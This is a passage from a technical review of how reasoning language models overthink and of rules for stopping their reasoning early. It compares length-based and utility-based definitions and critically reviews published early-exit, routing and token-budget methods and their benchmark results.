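| Utility-based, where the return first falls below 1 point | After sub-thought 2 | 1,500 |
| Utility-based, where the return falls below 1 point and stays there | After sub-thought 6 | 500 |

The length-based rows use Zhang and colleagues' formal version, which leaves out questions the model gets wrong without thinking. The table assumes that the visible answers are equally long, so the difference in length comes entirely from the trace. The length-based definition can't identify a point within the trace where overthinking starts.

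The first-correct-prefix row assumes that the model's single answer is wrong with an empty trace and correct after one sub-thought. A single correct answer can be luck, so the starting point would vary between runs.

The last two rows differ because a return can drop below the threshold and recover. Stopping after the second sub-thought saves 1,000 tokens compared with stopping after the sixth, but lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, and mention in a footnote that they ignored an initial fall in performance at one sub-thought. Without that exception, their definition, taken literally, would have put the convergence point near the start of the trace.

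Waiting until the return stays below the threshold isn't always right either. Accuracy rises by 20 points from the second sub-thought to the sixth, an average of five per sub-thought. The model should therefore continue to the sixth if each sub-thought costs less than five points, and stop at the second if each costs slightly more. But with a threshold of six points, the rule in the last row would place the convergence point after the fifth sub-thought, because the fifth returns 21 points. Continuing from the second to the fifth costs 18 points and gains only 15. A threshold on the slope gives the best stopping point if returns never rise from one sub-thought to the next. Otherwise, one has to compare the total gain with the total cost.

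### Why a one-step rule stops too soon

Hay and colleagues call a rule myopic if it stops whenever the next step isn't worth taking on its own. They explain that such a rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) describe related work on human planning, in which the value of a computation includes the value of the later computations it makes possible.

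Hay and colleagues prove that when the myopic rule continues, the best policy continues too. They also prove that stopping is right if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state that further reasoning could reach. The invented curve doesn't meet this condition for stopping after two sub-thoughts, because the myopic rule would continue if it reached the fourth.

A one-step rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but the Othello program they built on it soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

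A rule that estimates the next return from recent ones can also fail in practice because recent returns may not predict the size of the next improvement. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed long agent runs, in which a model makes repeated attempts at a task and keeps its best score. They compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Runs that had gone longer without improving were less likely to improve at the next step, but their next improvement was no smaller. Its size depended on headroom, the gap between the run's best score and the level other runs reached.

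In one example, two runs had each spent about 10% of their time budget without improving. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0. A rule based only on the recent lack of progress would have treated both runs the same way.

A reasoning model can replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas these agents never lose their best score. But a flat stretch in a reasoning trace is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have finished the problem or may be stuck far from the answer.

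### What a utility-based definition adds

Despite these difficulties, a utility-based definition has a large advantage over counting surplus tokens because it identifies where to stop. Two traces with the same surplus can reach the answer at very different points, and the convergence point records that difference.

This definition also allows long reasoning on hard questions, as long as the reasoning keeps improving the answer. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that accuracy peaks at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Their exact figures are unreliable, but one would expect the peak to come later on hard problems. A single length limit would be too generous for the easy problems or too strict for the hard ones, while a single threshold on the benefit of further reasoning could suit both.

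The definition can also count long, hopeless attempts as overthinking. Zhang and colleagues' length-based formula leaves these out because the non-thinking answer is wrong. Such attempts seem to be common. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. People spent longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones.

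That pattern suggests that people are better than models at giving up when further effort is unlikely to help. The comparison is imperfect because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result for models comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle. A weaker model might write more and also fail more often. When Wang analysed people and models separately on a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups.

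A utility-based definition also makes disagreements about overthinking easier to resolve. On the hypothetical curve, one person might stop the model at 70% accuracy while another lets it continue to 90%. They may agree about everything the model did and differ only in how much they value a right answer.

### Objections and replies

The value of computation has always been an expectation based on what the agent believes, so it can be estimated without knowing the right answer. Such expectations can come from a model's hidden states while it is still reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' case study graded every answer afterwards, so its method can't calculate the return on further reasoning while the model is still working.

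Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a probe called BELT to estimate four probabilities at each possible stopping point:

- *Now* is the probability that the current answer is right, which is the commitment.
- *End* is the probability that the final answer will be right, which is the verdict.
- *Later* is the probability that a right answer will be available at some later point, even if the model then loses it.
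- *Same* is the probability that the current answer matches the final one.

None of these depends on the price of a token. If the price changes, a developer can keep the probe and refit only the simple rule that turns its estimates into a decision. The probe needs graded answers only for training, for which Ni and colleagues used several thousand mathematics questions. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the gap between verdict and commitment is often only a few points, so fairly small errors in the estimates could reverse the decision.

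Zhang and colleagues' thresholds are harder to defend. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0 for one model and 1 for the other after looking at the accuracy curves, and the result depends on that choice. With a threshold of 0, Qwen3-32B's convergence point would not have been the eighth sub-thought, because the ninth added 0.30 points. This is a problem with the case study, not the definition, because a user can calculate a threshold in advance. If a sub-thought takes 500 tokens, it costs 2.5 cents at Astra's rate. For someone who values a right answer at $2.50, the threshold is therefore one percentage point, whichever model they use.

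Averages cause a different kind of error. If half the questions in a set need two sub-thoughts and the other half need fourteen, the average curve is flat at the eighth. At that point, half the traces should have stopped six sub-thoughts earlier, and the others need six more.

Real problems differ in a similar way. Zhou, Rong and Lin generated eight traces per problem, and on five problems, at least five of the traces reached a right answer early and then lost it. If every problem had carried the same risk, we would expect no problem to have that many losses. Commitment and verdict avoid the averaging problem because they apply to a single prefix, but measuring them directly takes a lot of compute because it requires many continuations from that prefix.

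Accuracy can also leave out part of the value of checking. Suppose a model's answer is right 80% of the time. Acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and doing nothing gains 0. Acting on every answer then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4, which is zero.

Suppose a check never changes the answer but separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones. The check passes in 80% of cases, and those answers are right 95% of the time. It fails in the other 20%, and those answers are right only 20% of the time. Accuracy is still 80%, so the check has no return under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But if a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, a user who acts only when the check passes now gains an average of 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 4), or 0.6 per question. Russell and Wefald's theory captures this benefit because doing nothing is one of the available actions.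 The remedy is to measure performance by what happens when people use the answer, which is harder than grading it.

Some benefits of further reasoning appear outside the response that contains it. For example, Kang and colleagues found that models trained on traces with more reflection gave better first answers.

### Length as a special case

Zhang and colleagues argue that the length-based definition is a special case of theirs, in which $\Delta\text{Thought}$ is the difference in total length between thinking and non-thinking outputs. The two definitions have a similar form, but the claim is only loosely true.

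One difficulty with the utility-based definition is choosing the threshold $\varepsilon$. When a model already answers a question correctly without thinking, a correct answer with thinking has a return of exactly zero. This isn't below a threshold of 0, the value used for Qwen3-235B, so the definition taken literally would not count the extra text as overthinking, while the length-based definition would count all of it. To make the two agree, $\varepsilon$ has to be slightly above zero, which amounts to a very small penalty on thinking.

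Using the total difference in length also replaces a marginal return with an average one. On the invented curve, accuracy rises from 40% to 90% over eight sub-thoughts, an average of 6.25 points each. The trace as a whole would meet a one-point threshold, even though its last two sub-thoughts add nothing. The thinking and non-thinking responses are also separate, so the trace has no point where the shorter response ends and the surplus begins. The length-based definition is better understood as a rough version of the same comparison, with a different baseline and a restricted set of questions.

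That rough version is often the more practical measure. It requires only two responses to each question and their token counts, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models with hidden traces, as long as users can turn thinking off. The truncation experiments by Guan and colleagues needed about 500 extra answers for a typical trace. Length also works well on questions like 2+3, where accuracy is close to 100% with or without thinking and almost any extra text is waste. A developer can check whether a new model has become more verbose on such questions by comparing token counts.

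## Testing rules for when to stop

Nobody can know in advance how much the next thousand tokens will improve an answer, even if the user has already set a penalty for each token. A practical stopping rule has to estimate the improvement from available information, such as the question, the trace so far, or the answer the model would give now. Most of the rules researchers have tested save tokens, but few do so without losing accuracy.

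### Routing, budgets and early exit

Three main strategies limit how much a model thinks. Routing determines whether the model should think at all before it answers. A fixed budget, also set in advance, caps the number of thinking tokens. Early exit monitors the trace as the model writes it and can end the thinking partway through. The effort levels in commercial models act as a loose budget.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early exit as a cycle. At each checkpoint, the method calculates a signal from the trace so far, such as the model's uncertainty or how often its tentative answers agree. If the signal passes a threshold, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model answers. Otherwise, the model continues reasoning. Some signals come directly from the trace, while others require forcing the model to answer at every checkpoint, which uses extra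 tokens.

### Counting checks and backtracks

Zhang and colleagues derived two early-exit rules from their TRACE graphs. The self-looping rule stops the model after it has checked the same answer *k* times in a row. The backtrack rule stops the model when it abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an answer it has already proposed. The researchers tested both rules on the level 3 date questions.

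| Model | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 52.87% | 2,722 |
| Qwen3-235B | Two checks | 62.23% | 1,315 |
| Qwen3-235B | Two checks, or a backtrack | About the same | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 83.84% | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | Two checks | 68.90% | 1,874 |
| Qwen3-32B | Three checks | 80.18% | 2,463 |

Stopping after two checks roughly halved the output of both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B, but it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 9 points and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 15. Qwen3-32B follows the Late Landing pattern, in which early answers are usually wrong, so it probably checks many wrong answers twice before correcting them.

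Allowing Qwen3-32B a third check added 11.3 points for 589 more words, or about 19 points per thousand words. Moving from three checks to full thinking added only 2.4 points per thousand. Three checks is a reasonable setting for this model, but two is better for Qwen3-235B, so a developer would have to tune the rule to each model using questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings on the same date questions they report, so the rules might do less well on new ones.

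The rules also need a way to recognise a check or a backtrack as it happens. TRACE's labeller uses the finished trace and the correct answer, so a live system would need a different labeller. The word counts don't include the computation that labeller would use.

### What perfect stopping could achieve

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* calculates how well each strategy would do if it always made the best choice. It uses the truncation measurements described earlier, from 16 traces per question. For each average budget $B$, a program that knows the right answers finds the stopping points with the highest accuracy:

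$$F(B)=\max\ \text{average accuracy}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{average thinking tokens}\le B$$

Plotting $F(B)$ against $B$ gives the strategy's frontier. Routing uses either no thinking or full thinking for all 16 traces of a question. Fixed budgets give each question its own token limit, which its 16 traces share. Early exit gives each trace its own stopping point.

Suppose a model writes two 1,000-token traces for a question that it gets wrong when it answers without thinking. In the first trace, it reaches the right answer at 200 tokens but switches to a wrong one at 700. In the second, it reaches the right answer at 800 tokens and keeps it.

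- Routing can get one of the two right, at an average of 1,000 tokens.
- A shared limit of 200 tokens also gets one right, at a fifth of the cost. No shared limit gets both, because the first trace loses the answer before the second finds it.
- Early exit can stop the first trace at 200 tokens and the second at 800. It gets both right at an average of 500 tokens.

A budget can reproduce either of a router's choices if its limit is set to zero or to more than the longest trace. Early exit can reproduce any budget by stopping at its limit. With perfect choices, early exit must therefore do at least as well as budgets, and budgets at least as well as routing. This order follows from the definitions, so the experiment contributes by measuring the gaps. Full thinking scored 72.3% on average.

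| Strategy | Share of tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy | Share of tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | About 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budgets | 35.0% | About 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | About 81% | 58.6% |

Even a perfect router would improve accuracy by less than a point on these benchmarks, although it could save more than a quarter of the tokens. Early exit has much more potential, but the table overstates it. The highest accuracy listed for early exit is the accuracy of full thinking plus the 9-point degradation measured earlier, which fell to about 7 points when extrapolated to an unlimited number of answers. The maximum accuracy for early exit is therefore probably closer to 79%.

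The 14.2% figure also depends on knowing which traces will never reach a right answer, because the program uses no tokens on them. A real rule would have to recognise such traces early. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used hidden states to predict which of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces would fail to finish. The best probe had an AUC of only about 0.61, which is too weak for practical use, according to the paper.

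OTBench, a benchmark built from these measurements, compares one published method from each strategy with its frontier:

- ThinkSwitcher, a router, predicts a model's accuracy on a question with and without thinking.
- Predictive Scheduling predicts a token budget for each question.
- ThinkBrake, an early-exit method, ends the thinking when the end-of-thinking marker is nearly as probable as the most likely other token.

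All three fall below their frontiers. The paper shows the gaps only on a graph and gives no exact figures. The comparison may be unfair to the methods because OTBench uses adapted versions of them. For example, it trains Predictive Scheduling to predict the point where accuracy peaks, averaged over a question's traces, which isn't necessarily the best single limit for all of them.

### Replaying published rules

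Zhou, Rong and Lin tested practical stopping rules by applying them to recorded traces on MATH500 problems, 110 from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 80 from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and counted each forced answer as 48 extra tokens.

None of the 44 settings that could be run on the smaller model, or the 21 on the larger one, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The settings covered fixed truncation and several published methods that compare or vote on answers. The table shows three of the rules, along with full thinking and oracle stopping.

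| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Drift alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Checkpoint vote | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Answer agreement | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The answer-agreement rule stops reasoning when two consecutive forced answers match. It saved 42% of the smaller model's tokens but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the 1,183 tokens saved are worth about 6 cents, so the rule would make sense only if a right answer is worth less than 50 cents to the user. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) also argues that repeated agreement is not a safe reason to stop.

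The checkpoint vote used more tokens than full thinking, because its forced answers took more tokens than stopping early saved. The drift alarm, which Zhou, Rong and Lin designed, uses a trained predictor to stop thinking when the current answer seems to be getting worse. It was about as accurate as cutting the traces at a fixed length using the same number of tokens.

No rule could have raised accuracy much in this test, because each set of traces contained only two in which the model found a right answer early and then lost it. To help, a rule had to catch at least one of these without wrongly stopping many others. The drift alarm caught none for the smaller model and one for the larger, and it interrupted 13% and 14%, respectively, of the traces that would have kept their right answers.

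Requiring better accuracy with fewer tokens is also stricter than the utility-based definition, which allows a small loss of accuracy if it saves enough tokens. The gentlest token-saving rule on the smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points, or one trace out of 110. But losses that small were unusual. Of the 21 token-saving settings on that model, only four had confidence intervals that reached zero, and the worst lost 45.5 points.

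Zhou, Rong and Lin acknowledge that their replays don't rule out useful early exit. They had not saved token probabilities, so they couldn't test rules based on confidence or entropy. The gap between their checkpoints was also about ten times the length of a typical reasoning step, and two of the published rules never stopped a trace at their original settings.

### Early stopping and harmful overthinking

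Caldarella and colleagues tested a similar agreement rule on models that answer questions about images. They made the model give an answer after every step and stopped it when the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Five unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Two unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

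They conclude that early stopping reduces verbose overthinking but not harmful overthinking. The reduction in verbose overthinking is clear, since the traces became 48% to 70% shorter.

The increase in the harmful rate is harder to believe. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of traces that contained a right answer at some point, which is 76.6% without early stopping. Stopping a trace sooner can't add right answers to it, yet the share rises to 82.7% with the five-answer rule. If the traces were the same, the harmful rate could have been at most 12.3% with the five-answer rule and 13.4% with the other. The stopped runs may have used different traces, but six points is a large difference for that to cause.

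The fall in accuracy is better evidence against the rule because it means early stopping lost more right answers than it gained, regardless of how the harmful rate changed.

Caldarella and colleagues also compared two trained models. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether to reason, used 11.2 steps on average, while VL-Rethinker used 23.4. DualMind-VLM's accuracy was almost the same (66.3% versus 66.6%), and its harmful rate was lower (8.6% versus 11.1%). The models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that routing can reduce both kinds of overthinking.

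### Stopping when a model seems stuck

Agreement rules stop a model when it seems to have finished. RPDI-EE, a method introduced by Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, instead tries to detect when the model is stuck. It needs no training and no forced answers. The paper comes from much the same team as OTBench.

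The method relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the entropy is

$$H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. In a sample of 45.9 million tokens, the 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The tokens that contributed most were mainly words that signal a change of direction, such as "wait" and "but". Average entropy is therefore a rough measure of how often a model changes direction, and it doesn't require a list of keywords.

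RPDI-EE works as follows:

1. It records the entropy of every token as the model reasons.
2. It averages the entropy over the last 512 tokens and over the whole trace so far.
3. It divides the recent average by the overall average. A ratio near 1 means the model is changing direction about as often as usual.
4. At the end of a unit of text, it checks whether the ratio exceeds 2.0. If so, it inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model answers.

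For example, if the overall average is 0.30 and the recent average is 0.66, the ratio is 2.2 and the model has to stop. If the overall average is 0.40 instead, the ratio is 1.65 and the model continues. Dividing by the overall average adjusts the rule for hard problems, where a model changes direction more often throughout.

The rule can't shorten brief traces. The last 512 tokens are part of the whole trace, so their total entropy can't exceed the trace's total, and the ratio after $i$ tokens can't exceed $i/512$. The ratio can therefore pass 2.0 only after 1,024 tokens, so the rule would not have shortened DeepSeek-R1-Preview's 936-token response to 2+3.

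Guan and colleagues tested eight models on seven mathematics and science datasets. They report an average gain of 3.9 points, although the gains they list for the eight models average 4.3. These are four of the results.

| Model | Accuracy, full thinking | Accuracy, RPDI-EE | Tokens, full thinking | Tokens, RPDI-EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0% | 43.4% | 9,738 | 8,934 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.2% | 61.8% | 7,558 | 7,186 |
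| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.6% | 75.5% | 6,814 | 6,280 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.6% | 89.7% | 11,123 | 10,921 |

The token savings are small, at 2% to 8%, so the method's appeal is the gain in accuracy.

### Why these gains differ from the replays

RPDI-EE improved accuracy and saved tokens on the same two small models for which no replayed rule did both. This is partly because the replays couldn't include rules based on entropy. The replays also used mathematics problems on which these models rarely lose a right answer after reaching it, whereas Guan and colleagues included much harder questions.

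The larger problem is the baseline. Guan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can cause endless repetition, and limited the R1-Distill models to 16,384 tokens. OTBench used ordinary sampling and a limit of 32,768. The next table compares the two papers' results on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Full thinking, greedy | RPDI-EE, greedy | Full thinking, sampled (OTBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3% | 24.8% | 51.8% |
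| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.5% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.1% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 74.8% | 77.8% | 72.7% |

With ordinary sampling, the three R1-Distill models scored 7 to 19 points higher without any stopping rule. RPDI-EE's 8.6-point gain for the 32-billion-parameter model shrinks to about one point when compared with the sampled baseline, and its gain for the 14-billion-parameter model becomes a loss.

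With greedy decoding, the smallest model scored only 6.1% on these four-option questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its responses must have ended without a usable answer, probably because they ran out of tokens. Any rule that makes such a model stop and answer can look good, even if it can't detect overthinking. Dynasor-CoT, which stops when three forced answers in a row agree, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3% to 45.5% with less than a fifth of the tokens. That is still below the model's 51.8% with ordinary sampling.

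The result for Qwen3-30B is more encouraging, because its greedy baseline was not unusually low and both papers gave it the same token limit. However, its three-point gain on GPQA amounts to only six of 198 questions in a single run. Testing RPDI-EE with ordinary sampling and several runs per question would show how much of its advantage remains.

### The cost of asking for an answer

RPDI-EE also avoids the extra tokens used by forced answers, which other methods sometimes leave out of their results. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* forces an answer as often as every 64 tokens, allows up to 32 tokens for each, and counts all of these tokens. Suppose a rule with that schedule stops a 4,000-token trace at 2,000. It appears to save 50%, but its 31 forced answers could use another 992 tokens, which would reduce the saving to about 25%.

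The effect on speed can be worse. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) timed several methods on the R1-Distill models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. DEER, which also relies on forced answers, was slower than full thinking on both models, even though it shortens the trace. Dynasor-CoT was faster than full thinking on the smaller model but much slower on the larger one. The paper's own method, PUMA, forces an answer only where a lightweight detector finds redundant text. It was 1.40 times as fast as full thinking on the smaller model and 1.28 times as fast on the larger.

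Forced answers can add little computation if a method uses them sparingly. *SABER* (2026) reports that they made up only 3.8% of the reasoning on average, and that response time fell by 48.8%.

### Choosing a rule for a particular use

An adaptive rule is worth its extra complexity only if it beats a simple cutoff. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports a clear advantage on MATH500, where its probe kept 98% of full accuracy while saving 26% of the tokens. Cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length lowered accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. But that is a weak baseline because it shortens even the briefest traces, whereas a fixed token budget cuts only the long ones.

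Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared learned early-exit rules with a single token budget for all questions. They tested each candidate on a sample of the questions it would have to handle, and set a limit on how often early exit could get a question wrong that full reasoning gets right. From the candidates that met this limit, they chose the one that used the least compute, including the compute for forced answers.

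Across four models and five benchmarks, neither approach was always better. With the limit set at 5%, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the budget on mathematics questions with Qwen3, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, it saved fewer tokens than the budget on average. In 8 of 15 settings, changing the limit changed which approach saved more tokens, so developers may have to repeat the comparison for each model, question type and acceptable loss of accuracy.
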